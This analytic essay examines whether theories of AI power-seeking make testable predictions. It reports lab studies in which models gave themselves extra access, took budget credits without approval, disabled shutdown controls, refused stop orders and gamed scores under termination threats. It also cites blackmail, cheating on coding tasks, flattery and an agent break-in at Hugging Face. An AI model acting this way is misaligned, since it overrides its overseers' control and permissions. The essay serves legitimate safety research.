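In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer. They defined power seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what a task requires. The tasks were routine, such as setting up remote login, and required no extra access. A model that set up the login and also gave itself permanent access would count as seeking power.

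Each model had ten long conversations under each of four conditions, with ten tasks per conversation, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. The prompt contained a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both, or neither.

Another AI model read the records and flagged 51 tasks as power seeking, and two human annotators confirmed 40 of these. From the 11 false alarms, Azarm and colleagues estimated that the AI judge wrongly flagged about 0.4% of harmless tasks, and they lowered every model's rate accordingly. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other five were between 0.28% and 1.54%. Gemini's rate probably still overstates its power seeking, because it often started on tasks nobody had assigned or invented new ones, behavior the researchers attributed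 to confusion rather than strategy.

To check that the judge could recognize power seeking, the researchers ran 40 sessions in which the prompt told Gemini to gain extra privileges, widen its role and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40, but it could still miss subtler cases. The annotators first checked 51 tasks that the judge had not flagged, and found no power seeking. That result is compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%, which would mean about 157 missed tasks, four times the number of confirmed cases. They then checked more tasks and again found no misses, which lowers the maximum plausible miss rate. They assumed that the remaining tasks contained no power seeking.

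The threat of termination did not raise the overall rate. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks under the threat alone, compared with 14 when the prompt contained neither addition. A gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five, so it is not evidence that threats reduce power seeking. But one model, Claude Opus 4.6, did respond to the threat. It kept checking its score against the 70% limit and went back to repair earlier tasks, and its output openly gave staying above the limit as the reason.

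The headline rates also exclude cases in which a model refused an order to stop. In some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert that ordered the model to abandon its work and included a code that the original prompt had told it to expect. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for signed credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts, arguing that someone had stolen the code. The researchers scored these refusals separately, as resistance to changes of goal. Yet ignoring an order to stop comes close to their definition of power seeking, and including these refusals would have made the rates for the two models many times higher. A careful human administrator might also distrust such a message, so refusing it isn't clearly a bid for power. A critic and a defender could therefore report very different rates from the same records.

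### Instrumental Choices

The other test changed one condition at a time. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The model can scale the service down and request more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts involve disabling a shutdown control or using someone else's account with higher privileges. A program checked the state of the computer afterward, so the score almost never depended on anyone's interpretation of the model's reasoning.

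Ten models each did seven tasks in eight versions, three times per version, for 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Three of the tasks accounted for 73. The reported differences between versions suggest that the rules allowed the shortcut in 18 of the 86 runs, so there were fewer actual violations.

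In the basic version, where the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers made the task impossible to finish by the official procedure, models took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points, and explicit permission raised it by 6.2. Describing the task as critical made no difference, and adding that the outcome was a matter of survival did not raise the rate.

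The most informative comparison is between two versions in which the rules permitted the shortcut. Models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and about 0.5% when it didn't. The difference is in the direction predicted by the pursuit claim, and the prediction could have failed. But any agent trying to finish a task will prefer useful actions to useless ones. To test whether agents favor power in particular, researchers would have to compare shortcuts that bring access or resources with equally useful shortcuts that don't, across many unrelated tasks.

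The records don't suggest that the models had long-term plans. In 83 of the 86 cases, a review of the records supported the reading that the model had used a shortcut to finish its task, and in 74 of these it had tried the official procedure first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. They also reran the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most cases. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when the prompt repeated the rule and 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report being stuck.

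Two months after these results came out, agents broke into Hugging Face. Many of them were in the same position as the models in the blocked version, where models broke the rules most often.

### What a low rate shows

These results count heavily against the claim that any capable agent will seek power when it can, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every agent. GPT-5.5 took no shortcut in 168 runs, including 21 where the official procedure could not succeed. On the blocked budget task, it reported the shortfall and left the work unfinished, while another model with the same tools, GLM-5.1, took the credits.

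Hardly any theorist puts the claim that strongly, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom did. A low rate is weaker evidence against their versions, partly because those versions lead us to expect low rates in most of the situations tested. When the official procedure worked in *Instrumental Choices*, models completed nearly every task, usually by that procedure, so they had little to gain from extra access. Even when it didn't work, they took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five.

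Defenders can say that the conditions for power seeking have not yet arisen, and can give several reasons. Current models mostly lack long-term goals, and a task of 25 steps gives an agent no time to benefit from power. Developers train models to follow rules, which may hide the tendency. A model may also suspect that it is being tested, although only 11 of the 1,680 records in *Instrumental Choices* contained clear signs of this. An agent that can't expect to win also has reason to wait, as Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power implies.

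Some of these explanations can be tested. If the rate is low because tasks are short, it should rise as tasks grow longer. The judge in *SysAdmin* flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Harder tasks take more steps, however, and Gemini's confusion may explain part of the difference. If the rate is low because models are trained to follow rules, a version of the same model without that training should seek power more often. It is harder to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, since it may not say so. The claim that agents are waiting for a better chance is consistent with anything observers could see today, so anyone who relies on it should concede that current rates are no evidence for the thesis either.

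*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses a design that would separate some of these possibilities. It first finds dilemmas in which a model gives the same answer every time. It then adds a threat to the model's survival if it gives that answer, and counts how often the model switches. It also asks the model about power when the model has no task to complete, so a preference for power can't come from wanting to finish one.

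A defender of the directional version of the pursuit claim could accept a test that might show it to be false. The test would use agents that work for weeks toward varied goals and have not been specifically trained against acquiring resources. They would do the paired tasks that this version calls for, with the honest route too slow to succeed. The claim would be false for agents of this kind if they exceeded their permissions no more often when extra access helped, or if the difference shrank in successive, more capable generations. The defender would have to agree beforehand not to explain the result by saying that the agents were biding their time.

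Such a test would need many more runs than the existing ones. Researchers need about 2,300 independent runs of each version to tell a rate of 1% reliably from a rate of 2%, and *Instrumental Choices* had 210. A difference that small can still matter. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and misuse their access in 1% of them, that is 10,000 cases a day, whether or not power seeking is the cause.

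## Generality, realism and precision in models of AI risk

*Instrumental Choices* measured what ten AI models did in seven tasks, but its results cover only those models and tasks. The power theorem covers every goal an agent could have, but applies only to agents that always choose perfectly. The American ecologist Richard Levins thought scientists who study complex systems cannot avoid such compromises.

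*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins 1966) begins by considering a model that copies nature in full. Levins guessed that it would need about a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would take a lifetime each. Computers could not solve the equations, and even a solution "would have no meaning for us". Hayek also saw missing data as a problem but thought that a computer could easily do the rest, whereas Levins expected that solving the equations and understanding the solution would be difficult too.

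### What to give up

Levins wanted models to be general, realistic and precise. He didn't define these terms, but roughly, a general model applies to many systems, a realistic one includes the factors that matter, and a precise one gives definite numbers. He argued that biologists cannot maximize all three at once, and that they had developed three strategies, each of which sacrifices one.

Some biologists, such as C. S. Holling and Kenneth Watt, gave up generality. They picked the few factors that matter to one species over a short time, measured them accurately, and computed predictions that hold only for that case. Holling studied how small mammals prey on an insect, the European pine sawfly, and Watt studied fishery yields.

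Others, including many physicists who had moved into biology, gave up realism. They wrote general equations for predators and prey that ignored time lags, the animals' physical condition and the effect of crowding on a species' own growth. They hoped their errors would cancel out or stay small, as when a physicist ignores friction.

Levins himself, like his colleague Robert MacArthur, gave up precision. In their models, they assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, or that a curve bends one way, without specifying an equation. Their predictions were therefore comparisons, for example between island and continental species.

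This last strategy is close to Hayek's algebraic theories, but Walras's equations lack only the data, whereas Levins also left the form of the equations unspecified. The prediction about apples still holds. As long as buyers want less at higher prices and growers offer more, a rise in demand alone raises both price and quantity, whatever the exact shape of the supply and demand curves.

Hayek thought theorists had to give up precision because they lacked the necessary facts. Levins thought they chose to, since a biologist who wants numbers for one fishery can often get them by ignoring other fisheries.

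### Results that several models share

Even a flexible model contains artificial assumptions, and its results may depend on them. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models gave similar results, he called the shared finding a robust theorem.

His example was the claim that species evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. Suppose that wet and dry years are equally common. A specialized type triples its numbers in a wet year and shrinks to a tenth in a dry one, while an all-rounder grows by 20% in either. After one year of each kind, the specialist has 0.3 times its original numbers and the all-rounder has 1.44 times. But if every animal visits both wet and dry places throughout the year, its success is the average of the two, so the specialist multiplies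 by 1.55 a year and the all-rounder by only 1.2. The all-rounder therefore does better when conditions are uncertain from year to year, but not when they merely vary within each year.

Levins derived this result from each of three models. One had two environments, and another had a continuous range of them. Both ignored heredity, so he built a third with a gene that comes in two variants.

Levins contrasted it with the claim that species able to multiply faster have smaller average populations. One can derive this claim from a standard equation for growth toward a limit, but adding outside predators can reverse it. If the limit is 1,000 animals and predators remove 10% of the population per year, a species that grows 20% a year when uncrowded settles at 500 animals, and one that grows 50% settles at 800. Levins concluded that nobody could assert the claim as a biological fact.

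### The dispute with Orzack and Sober

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober disputed both parts of the argument. They compared two equations for the growth of a population of size N. In the simpler one, the population grows at the rate rN, and the other adds a term αN² for crowding. Setting α to zero turns the second into the first, so the second covers every case the first does and more. It also includes another relevant factor, so it seems both more general and more realistic.

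Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had never denied this. A poor model can improve in every respect, and only a model near the limit of what is possible has to lose one thing to gain another. He also denied that zero is just another value of α. With r = 0.1 and α = −0.0001, the population levels off at 1,000, but with α at zero it grows forever.

Adding detail doesn't always make a model more realistic, either. The claim that plants need nutrients is realistic, but a model that lists only zinc and magnesium is misleading because it implies that nitrogen doesn't matter.

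Levins's reply is convincing, but it makes his claim weaker than people often think. A theorist cannot excuse a vague model by citing the trade-off without some reason to think that the model is already near the limit. The limit also changes over time. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, points out that Levins objected to maximizing all three because the resulting model would be unmanageable, and what counts as manageable has changed a great deal since 1966.

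Matthewson and Weisberg (2009), in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, asked which trade-offs are strict. Suppose one theory says that a 1% rise in a fruit's price cuts sales by between 0 and 2%, and another narrows this to between 0.4% and 0.6%. The narrower theory covers fewer possible fruits, but it may still cover all the actual ones if their figures lie in the narrower range. More precision therefore always reduces generality over possible cases, while generality over actual cases may fall or stay the same. The strict trade-off affects theories about future AI most, because nearly all the systems they are meant to cover are still only possible.

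Orzack and Sober also rejected the idea that agreement between models is evidence. If one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. But if every model is false, as Levins said his were, or if nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing.

Levins answered that his models were only partly false. Each combines a shared core with assumptions that vary between models. If the core implies a result when combined with any of these assumptions, and the assumptions cover every possibility, the core alone implies the result. One still needs observation to choose the core and test its implications.

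*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) developed this answer with an example about pesticides. Let r be the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which a predator catches prey, and b the number of new predators per prey caught. In the simplest model, the average number of predators is r/a and the average number of prey is m/(ab). With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, there are on average 100 predators and 500 prey. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, which changes the averages to 80 predators and 700 prey.

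The simplest model also predicts that both populations will oscillate forever, but this result disappears once the model limits the prey's numbers. The pesticide's effect remains, even if the model also limits how much each predator can eat. The robust theorem is that, other things equal, a general pesticide favors the prey wherever the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. This is a pattern prediction with stated conditions. The pattern appeared in the 1940s, when California growers sprayed citrus groves with DDT. The spray killed the ladybirds that had kept a scale insect in check, and the scale insect multiplied.

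Weisberg accepts Orzack and Sober's point that agreement between models does not confirm a theorem. In his view, agreement shows which theorem deserves attention, and confirmation comes from earlier success in using the same kind of mathematics to describe the same kind of system. Houkes and Vaesen still doubt that the method is worth much. Their example is the use of predator-prey equations to describe how technologies spread. The equations' success in describing insects does not by itself justify trusting them for other systems.

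### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to put a number on catastrophe from power-seeking AI. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best people at important tasks (65%).
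2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems people use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power (40%).
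6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

In Levins's scheme, Carlsmith's premises belong to the strategy that gives up precision. Phrases such as "strong incentives" and "much harder" are realistic but vague, and no equation connects them. The probabilities come from Carlsmith's judgment, and small changes in them change the result a great deal. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles it, while lowering all six by ten percentage points cuts it to 1.6%. Reviewers who used the same premises gave overall probabilities from less than 0.001% to more than 75%.

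The product is also the probability that all six premises are true together, so it leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. For example, aligned systems might be only slightly harder to build than misaligned ones, but a careless company might build a misaligned one anyway. If such catastrophes are likely, the total risk is well above the product.

The probabilities are useful because they require Carlsmith to make specific judgments that he could have left vague, and those judgments have to be consistent with each other. Anyone who accepts his other figures but puts the third premise at 80% must accept a total of about 10%. The probabilities also make it easier to see where people disagree than if he had only called the risk "serious".

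But the numbers don't make the argument more precise in Levins's sense, in which a precise prediction is one that measurement can check. Popper's problem with probabilities is especially severe here, because the period up to 2070 will happen only once. If no catastrophe happens, that outcome will be consistent with estimates of 5%, 10% and 0.001%. The figure precisely describes how confident Carlsmith was. If he had written "between 1% and 15%", readers would have learned nearly as much about the world.

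### GATE and the laboratory

GATE, a model that the research institute Epoch AI published in 2025, calculates its forecasts from equations. One part of the model calculates how spending on chips and research increases the computation available to AI. Another turns that computation into the share of work tasks that AI can do. The rest models economic growth, with investors deciding how much to put into AI. Anyone can change the settings on a website and get a new forecast.

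This is the strategy that gives up realism. Levins's physicists hoped that small errors in their assumptions would cause only small errors in the results, but in models of automation they often cause large ones. For example (the numbers are not GATE's), suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and does a million times more of each, while the workers who did them move to the other half. If every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, output only doubles, because human work is the bottleneck. If plenty of one task can partly make up for too little of another, as a common textbook formula assumes, output rises about 1,400-fold. Output rises in both versions, and that direction is more trustworthy than either number.

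A laboratory test such as *Instrumental Choices* is precise and involves a real AI system, but its results apply narrowly. Levins made a similar point about biologists, who often vary temperature in the laboratory because humidity is harder to control, and so gain precision but lose realism. The AI test also loses realism, because the researchers invented the cloud budget and planted the shortcut. Its results do not carry over reliably to other models either. In *SysAdmin*, the rate of power seeking differed from model to model. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* treats the conflict between ease of experiment and breadth of application as something that scientists manage case by case, rather than a fixed limit. AI researchers can reduce this conflict by running the same test on many models and in many invented settings.

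### Whether their agreement counts

Carlsmith's estimate, GATE and the laboratory tests all give cause for concern, but this is not agreement in Levins's sense, which requires models that are alternative answers to the same question. GATE bears on Carlsmith's second premise, because it estimates how much money automation could make. Its AI systems do the work assigned to them, so it cannot show whether any would seek power. The laboratory tests bear on the third and fourth premises. Levins called models nested when one explains a quantity that another takes as given, and these are close to nested. Nested models can improve each other's inputs, but an error in one does not show up in the others.

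*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) opens with Charles Sanders Peirce's remark that reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibers and not a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. Carlsmith's argument is a chain. Six links that each hold with 80% probability all hold only 26% of the time. If six arguments each have a 20% chance of being sound, and any one of them would be enough, at least one is sound 74% of the time. The second calculation requires the arguments to be independent. If all six depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is sound cannot exceed 20%.

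The theorems about power seeking look more like the strands of a cable. Turner, Gallow and Tarsney each defined a random goal differently, but all found that an agent with such a goal has a bias toward keeping its options open. By Levins's standard, that result is fairly robust. The bias toward gathering resources is more fragile because it depends on how one defines a random goal, as the case of the clips and nails showed.

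Even the robust result depends on two assumptions that all three models share. The agent picks whatever it expects to value most, and its goals come from a process that favors no outcome in advance. The bias can disappear once the goals have to fit the agent's training, as in Krakovna and Kramár's model. Weisberg's question is then how often real systems meet these assumptions, and nobody knows this for trained networks. Biologists had long used their predator-prey equations before they relied on the pesticide result, but there is no comparable record of predicting what neural networks do by treating them as perfect choosers with random goals.

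Modelers can also lack independence because they read the same books and look to the same institutions for support. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* identifies the choice of which models to compare as one way such influences enter. Carlsmith wrote his essay at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded Epoch AI and many other groups studying AI risk. Shared funding doesn't make any of their results wrong, and researchers in the field do disagree. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, helped build GATE and later wrote the attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But like-minded researchers are less likely to try the assumption that would overturn a result. Dreamland, for example, came from Thorstad, a critic.

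## Whether the theory behind AI catastrophe makes testable predictions

The theorems about power describe an agent that picks whatever it expects to value most. Yudkowsky relies on the same picture when he predicts that advanced AI will kill everyone. In September 2021, during a long written debate, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked Yudkowsky which successful predictions the picture had produced.

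### What expected utility theory asserts

The picture comes from expected utility theory, which Tarsney also assumes. An agent that obeys the theory weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's plain version, people want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and prefer actions that will probably get them what they want most.

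Expected utility theory requires an agent's choices to be consistent with each other but doesn't restrict what the agent wants. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that 80% of their subjects preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so someone who multiplies values by probabilities must choose the same way in both. If people value only the money, the theory doesn't describe them exactly.

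A defender can answer that someone who gambles away a sure 3,000 also feels regret, and that the regret is part of the outcome. That may well be true, but if a theorist can add anything to the outcomes after seeing the choice, no choice could contradict the theory. Ngo raised a similar case of an agent who turns down money out of a sense of honor. Yudkowsky thought that an observer might see honor as a means to some further end, even if the agent never thinks of it that way. This is often reasonable, since a reputation for honor can be useful, but he set no limit on which motives an observer may reinterpret.

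The usual reason to expect advanced AI to obey the theory is that others can exploit an agent that doesn't. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a cent for each improvement. Starting with tea, he pays for cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, and has lost three cents. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo practice finding trades like these a few dozen times.

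The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, reconstructs this argument and concludes that it fails. An agent might violate the theory without being exploited. For example, it might be unable to rank a job in Paris against one in Rome, even if one of them paid $100 more. This violates the theory, because if the jobs had equal value, the agent would prefer the one with the extra $100. A trickster could get the agent to swap the Paris job for the Rome job, then swap back to the Paris job for $100 less. But the agent can avoid this loss if it remembers past offers and refuses anything clearly worse than one it gave up.

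A comment on the LessWrong post *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that expected utility theory approximately describes powerful agents. The second is that an AI will have and pursue an explicit set of values from the moment someone turns it on. Yudkowsky's argument for consistency does not establish the second claim, which rules out many more possibilities, including an AI that learns its values from people over time.

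### Ngo's demand

Ngo wanted predictions that someone had made before seeing the result. He pointed out that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and he expected a deep theory to provide insight in unexpected areas.

Yudkowsky replied that a theory as basic as expected utility theory rarely gets to predict something new, because people usually know it already from common sense. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which explains the human mind as a product of natural selection. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, and a skeptic can say that everyone knew that already. Yudkowsky argued that without natural selection there would be no reason for people to enjoy sex, and animals might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills. He said expected utility theory similarly predicts that if a regulation stops someone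 from making money in one way, that person will look for a way around it.

Yudkowsky also thought that Ngo applied the demand selectively. The only general problem solvers anyone has observed are natural selection and humans, so every forecast about advanced AI depends on a theory fitted to those two cases afterward. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions from an essay Ngo had cited, in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual progress. The complaint is fair, but it lowers the credibility of Christiano's theory without supporting Yudkowsky's.

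Yudkowsky made one advance prediction, that a large network trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will tend to give weights to outcomes and to possible courses of events, and roughly multiply them to divide limited resources between competing plans. Interpretability researchers could look for weights of this kind inside a network, but they would first need to agree on what would count as not finding them.

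In the comments on the debate, Ngo said that the hardest part is getting a theory definite enough to be wrong. He imagined someone applying fluid dynamics to the economy on the grounds that money flows and markets can be turbulent. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was confusing two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity could predict a new planet, he said, but calculus could not. Nobody would ask Newton to prove that calculus was powerful, but they could sensibly ask how he knew that the planets moved as his equations described. The comparison supports Ngo as much as Yudkowsky, because calculus alone rules out no orbit. The argument for catastrophe likewise needs evidence that real AI systems resemble the mathematics before it can rule anything out.

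Ngo also gave an example of a powerful idea that had misled its author. Yudkowsky had long argued that an AI could become far more capable by repeatedly improving itself, but deep learning then advanced very quickly without this, largely because companies used more computation. Yudkowsky accepted that he had made a mistake, but said that the idea was still correct and that he had overlooked a duller way to get the same result. In another conversation with Ngo in the series, Yudkowsky credited Dario Amodei with something like an advance prediction of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

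### Engines and bacteria

Readers of the debate offered better examples than Yudkowsky had. One was the French engineer Sadi Carnot's limit on how much heat an engine can turn into work. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of the heat into work. If someone shows physicists an engine that seems to reach 50%, they will look for a hidden energy source before they doubt thermodynamics. The reader who gave this example added that enough such engines would eventually change his mind. Another reader pointed out that the limit applies only to heat engines. An electric motor can turn over 90% of the electrical energy it receives into motion without breaking any physical law, so the prediction is useful only if that condition is stated.

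Another commenter derived a new prediction about bacteria from utility theory. Many bacteria can turn a substance A into B and also turn B back into A, which is useful when the supply of each varies. Suppose making B from A uses a unit of energy, and turning B back into A yields only A. If the cell behaves as though each substance had a value, it should make B only if B is worth at least as much as A plus the energy, and turn B back into A only if A is worth at least as much as B. Both conditions can hold only if energy is worthless, so the cell should switch off one of the two reactions. The full prediction is that at any moment a single set of values will account for every reaction the cell runs.

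He knew of no experiments on this, so it was a real advance prediction. If it failed, he expected biologists to find that the wasteful reaction does something useful that they had missed. If they looked and found nothing, he would count it as a big strike against expected utility theory. Brown fat is an example of a reaction with a use that is easy to miss. Its cells burn fuel without storing much of the energy in usable form, which seems wasteful, but the heat keeps newborn babies warm.

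If a bacterium seems to waste energy, a utility theorist can predict a hidden benefit for biologists to look for. Le Verrier rescued Newton's theory in the same way, by telling observers where to look for Neptune, and Popper recommended this kind of response to the Duhem-Quine problem. But a cell does so many things that a determined biologist can nearly always find some benefit, so the search needs a limit. Natural selection also predicts that bacteria will waste little energy, so finding a benefit would be only modest evidence for utility theory, and no evidence about what a future AI will want.

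### Easy calls and hard calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend their forecast by separating hard calls about the future from easy ones. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples. Anyone can predict that a given lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will come up, and that an ice cube in hot water will melt without following its molecules. *Book Review* quotes a related passage, in which they say it is a relatively easy call that people will eventually do things the laws of physics allow. The date and details are hard calls. In the online *Resources for Part II*, they accordingly say that their story of how an AI destroys humanity "isn't a prediction".

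Both examples are cases of Weaver's disorganized complexity, where haphazard details cancel out, and in both the forecaster knows the odds. A defender of Yudkowsky offered another example, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute, which has less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of lasting an hour. Physicists know this because they have observed enormous numbers of such atoms. For AI, people disagree about the odds, since nobody has data on superintelligent systems and what happened to the people who built them.

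The same defender cited the chess program Stockfish, saying that no human can predict its moves but anyone can predict that it will win. Barnett replied that the analogy assumes a great deal, because chess has two sides with opposite aims and an exact definition of winning. He asked why all AIs would form one side and all humans the other, why the AIs would want to win, and whether winning means owning more than people do or killing them. He accepted that superintelligence is physically possible and could be dangerous, but thought neither point comes close to showing that catastrophe is very likely.

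A commenter who shared Barnett's doubts proposed a more demanding comparison. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can say where it will appear in the sky on the nights before impact, even without knowing its color. A forecaster who knows how a process ends should likewise know some things about the middle, though not everything, and observations along the way can change the forecast. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, but further sightings cut it to almost nothing within days.

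Yudkowsky's defenders answered that some dangers give no such warning. Long before the first airplane, people saw birds fly and guessed that humans would too, without knowing anything about the designs in between. This answer works for the claim that superintelligence is possible. It works less well for the claim that training produces dangerous drives, because developers are already training AI systems and, according to the book, the drives are already visible.

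### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning that makes testable predictions only about superintelligent AI is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easy it would be to make them friendly, and later maintained that their theory had been compatible with them all along.

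Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of evidence from current systems: blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flattery by ChatGPT, models letting a person die to protect themselves in an invented scenario, xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots drawing some people into delusions. Their book's supplement presents these as behaviors that a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues find all six recognizably human and add that most chatbots rarely do any of these things.

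In one reply, a LessWrong user, S.K., pointed to behavior that looks less human. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post about it, and Claude models talking to each other drifted into what Anthropic called spiritual bliss. S.K. added that human drives in an AI would not be very reassuring, given what humans did under the Nazis.

The two sides cannot settle their dispute while each decides what counts as alien only after seeing what the models do. Mystical talk about spirals and bliss is easy to find in human writing, and since the models learned from that writing, almost anything they do will have some human precedent. The "human drives" theory is therefore nearly as hard to refute as the theory it is meant to replace. Both sides could instead list drives beforehand, have people rate how common each one is among humans, and then see which ones appear in new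 models.

Yudkowsky and Soares also treat evidence inconsistently. They say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this with suspecting a coworker who brings cookies of planning to poison the office. The comparison is a little unfair, since the coworker wasn't trained to bring cookies. But if misbehavior supports a theory, its absence has to count against the theory. Suppose someone is 50% confident in the theory that AIs have alien drives, and thinks that incidents like the six would appear with a probability of 90% if the theory is true and 60% if it is false. Seeing them should raise that confidence to 60%, and not seeing them would have lowered it to 20%.

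Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory behind AI catastrophe most naturally predicts that we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever do. If they are right, the theory is testable and has done badly. S.K. replied that no current model could take over or survive without people, so none has much reason to try. Defenders of the theory explain the low rates of power seeking in laboratory tests in the same way. In both cases, this defense means that the good behavior of current models can't be used to test the theory.

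Other defenders objected to the word "unfalsifiable". One argued that it only ever means that two theories predict the same things up to some date, so both are equally untestable until then. He compared pessimists about AI to people watching a fire approach a dog. Their predictions were bold compared with those of anyone who thought the fire would go out, but matched those of someone who expected it to grow and somehow spare the dog, at least until it reached the dog. This argument is right about two theories that each rule something out, but it doesn't help a theory that allows every outcome, which no rival can make testable.

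### Observations that would count

By Hayek's standard the book's main claim is a prediction, because it rules out humanity's survival if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Calling it unfalsifiable is therefore too strong. But survival could disprove the claim only after people had taken the risk, and if the claim is true nobody will be left to record the result. Observations that can be made earlier therefore matter a great deal, and both sides have named some or have made claims that imply them.

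| Observation | Counts against | Has that side named it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI makes two strawberries identical down to the cells, and no catastrophe follows | Yudkowsky | Yes, in 2021 |
| AI that can greatly raise world output is in use for five years or more | Yudkowsky | Yes, in 2021, with less confidence |
| Training a few good traits reliably brings others | Yudkowsky and Soares | Partly: they called early signs minor good news |
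| More capable models choose no more consistently between gambles than weaker ones | Using expected utility theory to predict AI | No |
| New models become harder to control despite their developers' fixes | Barnett and colleagues | Implied by their account of progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 |
| AI causes a serious harm that had no precedent in earlier systems | Barnett and colleagues | Implied by their view of which risks are plausible |

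Whether such forecasts can be tested depends on their wording as well as their subject. In the 2021 debate Yudkowsky wrote that he expected AI to kill everyone before companies sold self-driving cars. Two months later he changed "expect" to "would not be the least bit surprised". By 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities, which refutes the first version but not the second. He had also said that he would not be surprised by humanlike anime companions online, and xAI released one in July 2025. This should count in his favor no more than the driverless rides count against his reworded forecast.

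Barnett and colleagues argue that models have become far more controllable because companies found problems and patched them. Since they wrote, METR detected a record amount of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, which shows that the improvement has not been steady. The cheating did have clear precedents in o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as Barnett and colleagues had said to expect of future risks. The attack on Hugging Face a month later fits this prediction less clearly. Agents had cheated on tests before, but hundreds of them had not cooperated to break into another company, and whether that counts as a new kind of harm depends on how broadly one defines the earlier harms.

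## Conditional prediction and prophecy in AI forecasts

Popper thought that scientific predictions are normally conditional. In a 1948 address, *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences*, he called unconditional forecasts of the course of history prophecies. Yudkowsky attached no condition when he said that AI would kill everyone before companies sold self-driving cars. His later book with Soares has a conditional title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

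### Eclipses and revolutions

Popper attacked a doctrine he called historicism, "the view that the story of mankind has a plot". His main example was Marxism. A historicist reasons that because astronomers can predict eclipses far in advance, a social scientist who understood society well enough in 1780 should have been able to predict the French Revolution.

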